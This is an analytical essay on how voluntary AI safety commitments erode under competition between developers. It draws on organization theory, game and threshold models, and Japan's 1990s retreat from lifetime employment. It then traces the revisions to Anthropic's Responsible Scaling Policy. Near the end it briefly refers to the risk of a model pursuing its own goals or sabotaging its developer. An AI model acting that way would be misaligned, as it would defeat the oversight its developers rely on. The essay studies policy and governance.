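# How AI safety norms erode under competition between developers

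## What it means for a settled practice to be abandoned

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence follow practices meant to limit the harm their systems could do. They test new models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, hold back systems they consider too risky, and refuse certain uses. The leading companies adopted most of these practices voluntarily, many from 2023 onwards, and almost none began as law. Researchers, journalists and governments came to expect them. Some of those companies have since narrowed or withdrawn their promises, citing their competitors as a reason.

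Organization researchers have studied similar reversals in older industries for more than thirty years. They use the term deinstitutionalization for the process by which an established practice weakens or disappears. Their work lists pressures to look for when a company drops a safety practice. They still disagree about which practices organizations can drop at all, which matters a good deal for AI because its safety practices are only a few years old.

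### Commitments, norms and institutionalized practices

Many of the written promises are in frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a frontier developer (a company that trains models among the most capable of their time) sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards follow if a model has them. The evaluation organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a typical framework, the developer names a capability threshold, such as the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons.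 It tests its models at set times to see whether they are close to the threshold. If they are, it must tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and put stronger barriers in the way of misuse. If those safeguards are not ready, it must halt deployment or development, though this step is less common than the others. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve companies also planned to revise their frameworks over time, so a change of wording does not in itself break a promise.

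A commitment is a public statement by a developer that it will or will not do something. For example, Meta's framework, as METR quoted it, said "we will stop development" if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Such a statement binds, at most, the company that made it. Four of the twelve companies had set no condition for halting development, which suggests that each developer chose whether to promise a stop and that the field as a whole did not demand one.

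A norm is a practice that members of a field expect of one another and criticise each other for breaching. One example in AI is publishing a system card, a document that reports a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. When a large developer releases a model without a system card, or publishes the card weeks late, researchers and reporters complain, even if nobody had promised to publish one. These complaints are the best evidence that the norm exists.

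*Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan* (Ahmadjian and Robinson, 2001) describes an institutionalized practice as one that persists through social factors "above and beyond its technical or economic efficacy". People follow it because they take it for granted or because their surroundings require it. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* (Novotná, Dobbins and Henderson, 2012) traces that persistence to legitimacy, meaning a general assumption that the practice is proper, and to shared conventions about how the work is done, which reinforce each other. It is hard to find an AI safety practice that fits this description. The closest example in the industry is probably the table of benchmark scores in a launch announcement. Developers publish one with nearly every major model, though they haven't pledged to, and they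 often keep reporting tests on which every leading model scores close to the maximum.

If a company deletes a promise that no other company had made, it has ended a commitment but may not have eroded a norm. A norm has weakened when other members of the field stop expecting a practice and stop objecting to its absence.

### Oliver's theory

Institutional theory, which explains why organizations follow social rules, at first dealt mainly with how practices spread. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field grow more alike because they follow government rules, hire staff with the same professional training, and copy successful peers. Researchers paid much less attention to what happened to a practice after everyone had adopted it, a question Christine Oliver took up in *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992). Her definition of deinstitutionalization,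 quoted in *Deinstitutionalization revisited* (Aksom, 2021), covers both organizations that challenge an established practice and organizations that fail to reproduce it, so a practice can end without anyone deciding to end it.

Oliver sorted the causes into political, functional and social pressures, and under each she listed factors inside the organization and in its environment. No published study appears to have applied her list to AI developers. The nearest work, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), uses a different theory, which holds that people come to accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The right-hand column below is therefore a new and untested mapping.

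| Pressure | Oliver's factor | What it would look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Political, inside | Mounting performance crises | A model sells badly, and executives question the weeks that testing takes. |
| Political, inside | Conflicting internal interests | The product division wants a launch date that the safety team opposes. |
| Political, outside | Increasing pressure to innovate | A rival's release sets off a hurried response. |
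| Political, outside | Changing external dependencies | The company comes to rely on an investor, a chip supplier or a government customer that places no value on the practice. |
| Functional, inside | Changing economic utility | A safeguard that once won customers now costs more in lost sales than it brings in. |
| Functional, inside | Increasing technical specificity | Engineers work out exactly what a safety test should measure and conclude that the existing test measures something else. |
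| Functional, outside | Increasing competition for resources | Rivals bid up the price of chips and researchers, and safety work becomes dearer. |
| Functional, outside | Emerging dissonant events and data | A rival releases a model as capable as one the company held back, and no harm follows. |
| Social, inside | Increasing social fragmentation | Rapid hiring or a merger brings in staff who do not share the founders' reasons for caution. |
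| Social, inside | Decreasing historical continuity | The people who wrote a rule leave, and nobody remaining remembers what it was for. |
| Social, outside | Changing institutional rules and values | Governments that used to stress safety begin to stress national advantage. |
| Social, outside | Increasing structural disaggregation | Developers that once met in the same forums drift into separate camps and lose sight of one another's conduct. |

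Political pressure concerns who holds power and what they want. A practice weakens when its defenders lose influence, even if no one has shown that the practice fails. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes a setting in which this could easily happen. Safety teams, product teams and leadership at the frontier laboratories have different incentives and information, and safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release. Dependence on outsiders can have a similar effect. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard their scaling policies, an early name for frontier safety frameworks, once these became inconvenient. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they argued that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training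 runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded out of concern for safety must behave like a profit maximizer to keep their support. The argument depends on what these backers want. If a developer depended instead on an insurer or a large customer that feared an accident, it would have a reason to keep its safeguards.

Functional pressure comes from doubts about whether a practice works or is worth its cost. In the passage that Aksom quotes, Oliver expected such doubts when outsiders stop rewarding the practice, when social and economic measures of success conflict, or when an organization becomes clearer about its goals and can check whether the practice serves them. Abandoning a practice for these reasons is sometimes ordinary improvement, as when a laboratory drops a test because it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. But outsiders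 have difficulty assessing functional reasons, because a company that wants to drop a safeguard for commercial reasons will usually prefer to describe it as ineffective.

People decide to abandon a practice under political or functional pressure, but under social pressure it may lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Staff turn over, a new chief executive arrives, or two companies merge, and newcomers bring the habits of their former employers. Novotná and colleagues, who applied Oliver's ideas to health services, add that shifts of power between professional groups can break up an organization's agreement about what counts as proper conduct. Social and political pressures therefore overlap, and a wave of departures from a safety team could count as either, depending on whether people left because they had lost an argument.

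Competition appears in Oliver's list both among the political factors, as pressure to innovate, and among the functional ones, as a struggle for resources, and it can change what a safeguard is worth. Attributing a broken promise to competition is therefore only the start of an explanation. A board could restore the balance if a rival's launch has strengthened the product division against the safety team, but a board resolution will not pay for testing that has become too expensive for a company that is losing money. The list's weakness is its breadth. Almost any organization at almost any time faces one or two of the twelve factors, so finding one after a practice has ended proves little. Better evidence would be that the pressure rose before the practice weakened, and that similar companies under less pressure kept it.

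Two further forces, entropy and inertia, affect the speed of the decline. Entropy, a concept Oliver took from the sociologist Lynne Zucker, is a tendency to decay without any particular push, because people pass rules on imperfectly and the rules change a little each time. Inertia keeps a practice going through habit and fear of disruption after its support has gone. *Entropy and institutional theory* (Aksom, 2022) quotes a passage in which Oliver expected the two to exert "opposing forces" on the pace of deinstitutionalization. At an AI developer, entropy might look like a test plan that staff copy from one release to the next until nobody can say which threat it addressed. Inertia might come from release software that blocks a launch until someone has completed the safety section.

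Zucker concluded that institutions need continual upkeep. Aksom doubts this. He points out that neither Zucker nor Oliver settled what decays (the organization, the practice or the rules around it), and he asks how any practice could have become institutionalized if decay were the general tendency. In his account, entropy is a loss of useful information, and organizations with little information settle into the same patterns, so entropy produces conformity. If that is right, developers' ignorance about which safeguards work could stabilize whatever the leading companies do, whether that is a safeguard or a retreat from one.

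Under these pressures, a practice may dissipate, as people gradually accept and use it less. It may also be rejected, when people openly attack its validity, or replaced with another practice. A developer whose safety reports get shorter and later with each model is letting a practice dissipate. One whose executives declare that promises to pause make no sense has rejected a practice, and one that exchanges fixed capability thresholds for periodic risk reports has replaced one. Dissipation is the easiest to miss because nobody announces it. Replacement gets noticed, but observers often lack the information to judge whether the new arrangement protects people as well as the old one did.

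### Aksom's objection

Herman Aksom, an organization theorist at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, thinks Oliver's theory explains a real phenomenon but wrongly calls it deinstitutionalization. *Deinstitutionalization revisited* starts from older theorists' idea of an institution. People treat a fully institutionalized practice as a fact about the world, so they do not weigh its benefits and hardly ever think of alternatives. Oliver's functional pressure, however, requires people to examine a practice and find it inadequate, and people who can do that have already stopped taking it for granted. Aksom concludes that the pressures Oliver describes can end only practices that are popular but not institutionalized. He compares these practices to management fashions, which many companies adopt because they are useful or good for the company's reputation, then drop when something more promising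 comes along. True institutions, he argues, survive even when they are useless and costly.

He also holds that organizations become less free to abandon a practice as it spreads. Early adopters can drop it if it disappoints them, but later adopters face so much pressure to conform that, if dissatisfied, they can only keep its outward form and separate it from their actual work, which theorists call decoupling.

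Aksom's objection is conceptual, and he offers no new data for it. It is also nearly true by definition, because he proposes to judge whether a practice is institutionalized by whether organizations can still abandon it, so no abandoned practice could ever count against him. Permanent employment in large Japanese companies looks like a counterexample, since Ahmadjian and Robinson treat it as deeply institutionalized and it gave way in the 1990s. Aksom could answer that executives who were openly debating its costs no longer took it for granted, but the problem with this answer is that he could give it for any abandoned practice. He does concede that complete institutionalization rarely if ever occurs, which narrows the disagreement, since it means Oliver's pressures can affect nearly all practices that actually exist.

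The objection has more practical force for AI than for Japanese employment. The oldest frontier safety framework dates from September 2023, and people inside and outside the companies have argued about the merits of such frameworks ever since. No one in the industry finds the alternatives unthinkable. *Domains and processes for institutionalizing evidence-informed health policy-making* (Kuchenmüller, Boeira and colleagues, 2022) draws on 88 papers to describe how a practice becomes settled. It includes a stage of "semi-institutionalization", in which a practice's advocates are still working out the reasons for it and spreading it to others. AI safety frameworks are roughly at this stage, so Oliver and Aksom would agree that they are vulnerable to a shift of power or a rise in cost.

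If so, habit will give AI commitments little protection, and something else has to sustain them. Novotná and colleagues observe that an organization can sustain a practice for years on temporary outside support, such as a grant, without the practice ever becoming institutionalized. In AI the equivalent might be a few committed executives, or a period of intense interest from governments. A legal duty is more durable, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. "Erosion" may also be the wrong word when a company drops a promise two years after making it, because the norm may never have formed. That depends on whether other developers had begun to expect the practice and to criticise its absence. Decoupling also makes the text of a framework incomplete evidence, because a company could leave every line in place while its testers did less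 each time.

### Why competitors find it hard to hold back together

A practice that people do not yet take for granted depends heavily on each company's interest in keeping it, and competition can set that interest against the group's. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back. Suppose two developers with similar models are each deciding whether to spend three more months on testing. Each would most like to launch while the other tests, because it would then win the customers. Its second choice is that both test, its third that both launch, and its last to test alone. If these outcomes are scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, each company does better by launching whatever its rival does, scoring 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests and 2 instead of 1 if the rival launches. Both therefore launch and get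 2 when they could have had 3, and this can happen even if both care about safety.

This result depends on the assumed ranking. Suppose instead that each developer fears an accident enough to prefer testing alongside a careful rival to launching ahead of it, so that the 4 and the 3 change places. Each will now test as long as it expects the other to test. The companies then need assurance that their rivals are testing, which published test results or an outside auditor could supply. Under the original ranking, assurance doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival will test still does best by launching, and only a penalty or a reward would change its choice. It is not obvious which ranking describes the AI industry. Executives who say they would slow down if others did are describing the second, but they would have reason to say the same under the first. UChicago News' *Competition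 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a formal model in which firms may prefer a slower and safer race and still move resources from safety to speed as more rivals enter.

Developers could in principle agree on terms, but rivals who coordinate risk breaking competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of US antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even where the benefit is demonstrable. If a single company refuses a use on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, as Axios observed in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The first company then loses the business, while the customer gets much the same product elsewhere.

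Criticism from the rest of the field discourages companies from abandoning a settled practice, but how strongly depends on how many others have already abandoned it. Ahmadjian and Robinson attribute part of the spread of job cuts in Japan to what they call safety in numbers, meaning that as more companies cut staff, critics became less likely to single out any one of them.

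## Lifetime employment in Japan, 1990 to 1997

Ahmadjian and Robinson found this effect in a practice far older and more settled than any in AI. Lifetime employment, which they call permanent employment, was an unwritten promise by large Japanese companies to keep their regular male employees until retirement age, even in years when there was too little work for them. The companies hired these men straight from school or university and trained them in-house. Part-time and temporary workers, most women and many employees of small firms had no such promise. Schoppa's *Race to the Bottom?* (2006) puts the share of workers covered in the 1980s at 30 to 35%. "Lifetime" was an exaggeration. According to *The End of Japanese-Style Human Resource Management?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, about two-thirds of male white-collar staff in large companies stayed until fifty but only a third until sixty,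 because many older men retired or moved to subsidiaries.

### Why companies kept the promise

Employers first offered permanent jobs in the early 1920s, when labour was scarce and workers moved freely between factories. After the Second World War large companies extended the offer to make peace with militant unions. Companies and the state then presented this fairly new arrangement as an expression of traditional Japanese values, and people came to see it that way. By the 1980s economists in Japan and abroad were praising it as a better way to run a firm.

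Lifetime employment still had practical uses. Employees who expected to stay learned skills that were valuable only in their own company, and shared what they knew with colleagues. Pay rose with age, so a growing company could underpay its many young workers and overpay its few older ones, as Schoppa explains. Breaking the promise of lifetime employment was also difficult and risky. Japanese courts allowed a company to dismiss regular staff only under "a compelling and unavoidable necessity", such as looming bankruptcy. They expected it first to end overtime, stop hiring, transfer people to related firms and let temporary workers go. A government official told Ahmadjian and Robinson that people saw a company that cut its staff as a "bad company". Managers feared that graduates would avoid it, customers would buy elsewhere, and investors would take the cuts as a sign of desperation.

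Some of them knew this from experience. The economist Hiroyuki Chuma describes major staff cuts in the recession after the 1973 oil crisis, followed by many stable years. The Bank of Japan later attributed part of that stability to the damage the cuts had done to companies' image and union relations, which many thought was greater than expected. Yet according to Ahmadjian and Robinson, few people at the time saw these cuts as a retreat from permanent employment. The government was guiding the closure of whole industries, and workers moved to healthier affiliates. Whether a staff cut counted as a breach depended partly on how people explained it.

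Lifetime employment became harder to afford when the stock market fell and the boom of the late 1980s ended. Companies that had hired heavily now had slow sales, stronger foreign competitors and an ageing staff whose pay kept rising, and estimates of surplus employees reached six million. In Oliver's theory, this was functional pressure on a practice with strong social support. Companies began with measures that kept the promise of lifetime employment. In survey results that the Japan Institute of Labour reported in 1993, 40% of firms were saving money by cutting overtime, while just under 1% had laid off or dismissed workers or actively sought volunteers for retirement.

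Pioneer, a large electronics manufacturer, went further in January 1993, when it told 35 managers to retire early or lose their jobs at the end of the month. A spokesman said that some older employees "keep on staying and become a problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pioneer Tells 35 to Retire or Be Fired* (1993). The Japanese press treated the announcement as a sign that permanent employment was ending. Pioneer withdrew it several weeks later, probably because of bad publicity and pressure from the company's union, according to Ahmadjian and Robinson. Thirty-five salaries cannot have mattered much to such a large company, so people were reacting more to the open threat of dismissal than to the size of the cut.

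A year later Okuma, a machine-tool maker, lowered its retirement age from 60 to 56. *Major Corporation Lowers Retirement Age* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that this removed 150 of its 2,200 employees, about 7%. Okuma cut much more deeply than Pioneer, but did so through a new rule for everyone of a certain age.

### Who cut first and who waited

The Pioneer story suggests that companies that went first suffered for it, but a single company's embarrassment proves little. In *Safety in Numbers* (December 2001), Ahmadjian and Robinson looked for the same pattern among listed companies generally. The sample in their February draft was 1,638 companies in 18 industries, all listed in every year from 1990 to 1997. They counted a company as downsizing in any year when its workforce shrank by 5% or more, whether it had laid people off, encouraged early retirement, sent staff to affiliates or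 stopped hiring. They argued that even a hiring freeze broke the norm, because it left a gap in a system of promotion by age and let down the schools that supplied recruits each spring.

The draft gives these shares of companies for each year, with results for smaller and larger cuts alongside.

| Fall in staff | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
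| 2% or more | 17.5% | 12.6% | 14.2% | 19.1% | 31.1% | 43.8% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| 5% or more | 5.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| 10% or more | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% |

The draft's text puts the peak of 24% in 1997, but its table puts it in 1996, with a slight fall the year after. By 1997 more than half of the companies had cut 5% or more at least once, and more than a fifth had cut 10% or more. Nearly 6% of companies met the definition in 1990, before the recession, so some of these cases must be ordinary shrinkage, but the fourfold rise is far too large to dismiss that way.

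To find out which companies cut and when, Ahmadjian and Robinson used a probit model, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. The model computes a score for each company in each year. It multiplies each characteristic, such as size or profitability, by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the score into a probability:

P = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the characteristics, the b's are the weights, a is a constant, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of downsizing, a score of −1 about 16%, and −2 about 2%. The researchers estimate the weights that best fit what the companies did over about 13,000 company-years. A negative weight on size means that a larger company was less likely to downsize than a smaller one that was alike in everything else in the model.

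Economic trouble started the downsizing, and companies with low returns, falling sales or several years of losses were more likely to downsize. Among companies in similar trouble, large and old ones were less likely to. The same was true of companies that often ranked in the 1980s among the fifty most attractive employers in a well-known annual survey of graduates, and of companies that paid above their industry's average, which Ahmadjian and Robinson took as a sign of heavy investment in training. The published article adds companies with no foreign shareholders. All of these companies had more to lose by downsizing, because the press watched them or they depended on people who believed in lifetime employment.

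The companies that cut jobs early were therefore struggling companies that were smaller, younger or less admired, and companies with many foreign shareholders. American investment banks praised Japanese firms that announced job cuts, even though such cuts brought shame at home. But Ahmadjian and Robbins (2005) found that foreign investors mainly influenced firms without close ties to Japanese banks and corporate groups.

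In the United States, the sociologist Art Budros had found that large companies were instead more likely to downsize, and he thought this was because shareholders would notice if they did not. Prominence exposes a company to pressure from its audience, which may favor or oppose restraint. A prominent AI developer will feel pressure to keep a safety practice only if the people it depends on care about it.

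### How the restraint faded

Ahmadjian and Robinson then asked whether these differences lasted. For each year, they calculated the share of other companies that had downsized annually, averaged over the previous three years. This share ranged from 5.7% to 19.4%. They multiplied it by company size and added the product to the model, so that the effect of size could change as cuts spread. The weight on size was −0.255 when no other company had cut, and it moved towards zero by 0.774 times the share. For a company with no recent losses, the weight was about −0.21 at the lowest share and −0.10 at the highest, so about half the restraint associated with size had gone. Losses weakened this restraint further, and for a large company with two loss-making years behind it, the estimates imply none at the highest share.

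Age, reputation and high wages also mattered less as downsizing spread. Age is estimated to have stopped mattering when the recent downsizing rate reached about 19%, and high wages at about 18%. Because these are yearly rates, downsizing reached them only near the end of the period, when about half of the companies had cut staff at least once.

The paper attributes this change to safety in numbers, and adds that a company that cuts jobs late can tell its employees that everyone else is doing the same. It also tests some other explanations. Large companies might have had the money to wait longer, but their resistance to cuts still faded after the model allowed for their greater tolerance of losses. Growing pessimism about the economy does not fit either, since business confidence improved between 1994 and 1995 while cuts kept rising.

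Ahmadjian and Robinson found that job cuts in Japan remained closely tied to poor profits and sales until 1997. This is evidence against a more troublesome possibility, that downsizing had become respectable and companies copied it to look modern. If they had, healthy companies should have downsized too, as they had in the United States. Companies had stopped fearing the penalty for downsizing, but they had not come to admire the practice. However, the two researchers did not measure criticism directly, and their figures would look the same if companies had watched the first ones to downsize and learned that the penalty was smaller than they had thought.

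They also found that a company that had cut its workforce once was more likely to do so again. If companies had been spreading one large reduction over several years, past cuts should have predicted small reductions better than large ones, but they did not. They concluded that the first breach weakens resistance inside the company as well as outside it.

For cuts of 10% or more, large companies, old companies and those paying high wages showed no statistically significant loss of restraint as downsizing spread. Only the effect of reputation clearly weakened. Ahmadjian and Robinson suggest that cuts of this size stood out even in a year when many companies were making smaller ones. They expected companies making large cuts to find safety in numbers too once such cuts became common. The result may instead reflect how rare these cuts were. They occurred in fewer than 5% of company-years, against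 14% for cuts of 5% or more, and changes in rare events are harder to detect statistically. If Ahmadjian and Robinson are right, widespread small violations of a norm don't protect a company that commits a large one, and a field may tolerate late or thin safety reports for some time before it tolerates having none.

### A small difference between two groups

If each company waits for others to act, the outcome depends on who is waiting for whom. A game between two identical rivals cannot show this because it leaves out the differences between companies and the order in which they act. Granovetter (1978) modeled both in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person thinks the benefits of acting exceed the costs and joins in. His main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the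 crowd grows.

In a simple example, five companies all follow a norm. Company A will abandon it even if no others have, B will after one other has, C after two, D after three and E after four. A abandons the norm first, which leads B to do the same, then C, D and E. If only B's threshold were different, at two instead of one, A would still abandon the norm, but B and C would each be waiting for two departures, D for three and E for four. The other four companies would therefore keep the norm.

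Under Granovetter's general rule, the number who have acted after each step equals the number whose thresholds are no higher than the previous count. In the original group the count runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the altered group it runs 0, 1, 1 and stays there. The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2, yet an observer would probably describe the first field as cynical and the second as responsible, with one exception. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does in this way. He imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from one population, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%. Just over half of these crowds produced at most one rioter, though in a crowd with exactly that spread everyone would riot.

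Every company in the altered group could still leave. Granovetter let the actions of friends count double, and a company might give similar weight to its closest competitor. If B counts A's departure as two, B leaves, and C, D and E follow. The same can happen if a financial crisis forces C out early. B then sees two departures and leaves, D leaves after seeing three, and E leaves after seeing four.

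Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, studied such accidents by replacing the fixed threshold with a probability, so that members sometimes act too early, fail to act or change their minds. A little randomness could set off a stalled cascade. It also made the result depend less on the exact mix of thresholds, particularly in large groups. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the character of one or two of them probably matters a great deal.

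Japan fits this model loosely. Prestigious companies behaved as though their thresholds were high, and Pioneer resembles a company that began cutting staff, saw no other company doing the same, and reversed course. But thresholds can't be observed directly, and the recession must have lowered many of them at once by making surplus staff more expensive. Some of the rise in cuts would have happened even if companies had not influenced one another.

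### How much of the practice survived

Ahmadjian and Robinson concluded that the cuts of the 1990s had "effectively deinstitutionalized permanent employment". They accepted that many people would still have long careers with one firm, but predicted that companies would not return to the system of the 1980s. Data on individual workers show far more continuity. *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2017) estimates how many employees stayed with the same employer for another decade, using a government survey of more than 400,000 households held every five years. For example, if 50 in every 100 men aged 30 to 34 had been with their employer for at least five years, and ten years later 40 in every 100 men aged 40 to 44 had been with theirs for at least fifteen, the ten-year retention rate would be 40 divided by 50, or 80%.

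For university-educated men aged 30 to 44 who already had five years' service, the job retention rate stayed around 80% in every period from 1982–1992 to 1997–2007, including the worst of the recession. For American men aged 30 to 34 with the same education and service, the rate fell from close to 60% in the 1980s to about 40%, during a long economic expansion. The protected group in Japan did not shrink either, as the share of all workers aged 20 to 60 who had at least five years' service rose from 32.6% in 1982 to 37.5% in 2007.

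The burden fell on other workers, as retention worsened among mid-career hires and the young. Among university-educated men aged 30 to 34, the share with five years' service dropped from 67.8% in 1997 to 59.5% in 2002, though that generation had made up much of the difference by its late thirties. Companies also reduced hours and let real wages fall. Kambayashi and Kato add that the parts of the system supported one another, because if a company had broken its word to some employees, the others would no longer have been willing to learn and share skills useful only to that company. Schoppa emphasizes the law and the opportunity to expand abroad without closing factories at home. A manager at Canon, the camera and printer maker, told him in 2002 that its Chinese workers were as productive as its Japanese workers at 5% of the wage. The manager said Canon kept its Japanese workers "only because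 Japan has a lifetime employment system."

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Ahmadjian and Robinson counted companies whose workforce shrank, and a company can lose 5% of its staff by hiring nobody for a year or two while every established employee keeps his job. Kambayashi and Kato followed individual workers, but left out those over 44 at the start of each decade to avoid the effects of compulsory retirement. Their main measure would therefore have missed the men of 56 to 59 whom Okuma pushed out. Lechevalier, Dossougoin and colleagues (2014) suggest in *How did the Japanese Employment System Change?* that the findings also differ because companies had grown less alike, so the answer depends on which ones a researcher examines.

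Some erosion did come later. *Changes in the Japanese Employment System in the Two Lost Decades* reports a clear decline in lifetime employment among younger university graduates from the early 2000s, and suggests that many left because pay no longer rose with age as it once had. The norm still protected the employees it already covered, but it reached fewer new ones. An observer in 1997 who counted the companies that had ever broken the norm would have concluded too early that it was over, while one who looked only at the job security of men in their forties would have missed the change among recruits. Judging whether an AI safety practice has eroded likewise requires checking how much of the industry's conduct still follows it and whether it covers new companies and new kinds of product.

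Announcing the end of a norm too early can also damage it. In a threshold model, companies respond to the number of departures they believe have happened, so an exaggerated count can start a cascade as easily as a true one. In a 1998 poll, 95% of Japanese executives said that permanent employment was changing across the economy, 22.6% of them "drastically", while retention among core staff had barely changed. Companies kept those staff anyway, probably in part because the courts limited dismissals. An AI practice that relied on reputation alone would have no such protection against a false report that everyone else had abandoned it.

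## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause relied on reputation in this way. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it withdrew the promise and gave competition as one of its reasons. No law had required the promise, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy that contained it. The case is unusually well documented because the company logs its revisions to the policy and several of its employees have argued about them in public.

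The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic grouped the safeguards that its thresholds required into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, added stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had promised to pause if it could not meet standards that it had yet to write. In its announcement of the policy's version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had done this deliberately, hoping to define those levels once it knew more.

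### The wording from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, quoted this passage to a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear, in an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

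The policy also had an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer suspend a commitment under stated conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes the original clause as narrow. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have met that description.

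Version 2.0, in force from 15 October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own. Anthropic argued that its models would then add little to the risk the rival's already posed. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put these terms in a footnote. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but omits the wider exception. The promise now depended on how competitors behaved, though few people outside the company seem to have noticed.

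At the same time, the company admitted some small breaches of version 1.0. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin, according to its web page for the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk minimal, concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. A harmless breach followed by a looser rule is the pattern that theorists of normalized deviance warn about. But Anthropic also argued that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

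Version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, removed Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. That promise had partly made up for the higher levels being undefined, and Hubinger had cited it as evidence that the policy could halt scaling. The company now said that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its web page announced the new promise without mentioning the old one, so readers had to check the changelog to find it.

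Six weeks later, on 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that month.

Anthropic said that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of many people getting an unguarded model that could help with biological weapons, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) than through theft by one of a few skilled employees. This reasoning is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible a year earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that some colleagues had thought the standard required protection against theft by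 technical staff with authorized access to the weights, and that this was unrealistic in the time available. The deadline therefore probably influenced the standard as well as the threat analysis.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version drops the general promise to pause and turns the commitment to protect model weights against theft by states into a recommendation.

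Anthropic also dropped a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish an affirmative case, a written argument that it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the change did more to remove an obligation than to reduce what the company disclosed.

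Williams and Freund emphasize that the update weakened only promises about future safeguards. Anthropic promised unconditionally to maintain ASL-3 protection or better against chemical and biological misuse. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

The main additions concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, giving its view of the overall danger and its reasons for going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as better security and central records of all important development work. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk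 to justify a decision, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals'. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model past the new, higher research threshold and Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version.

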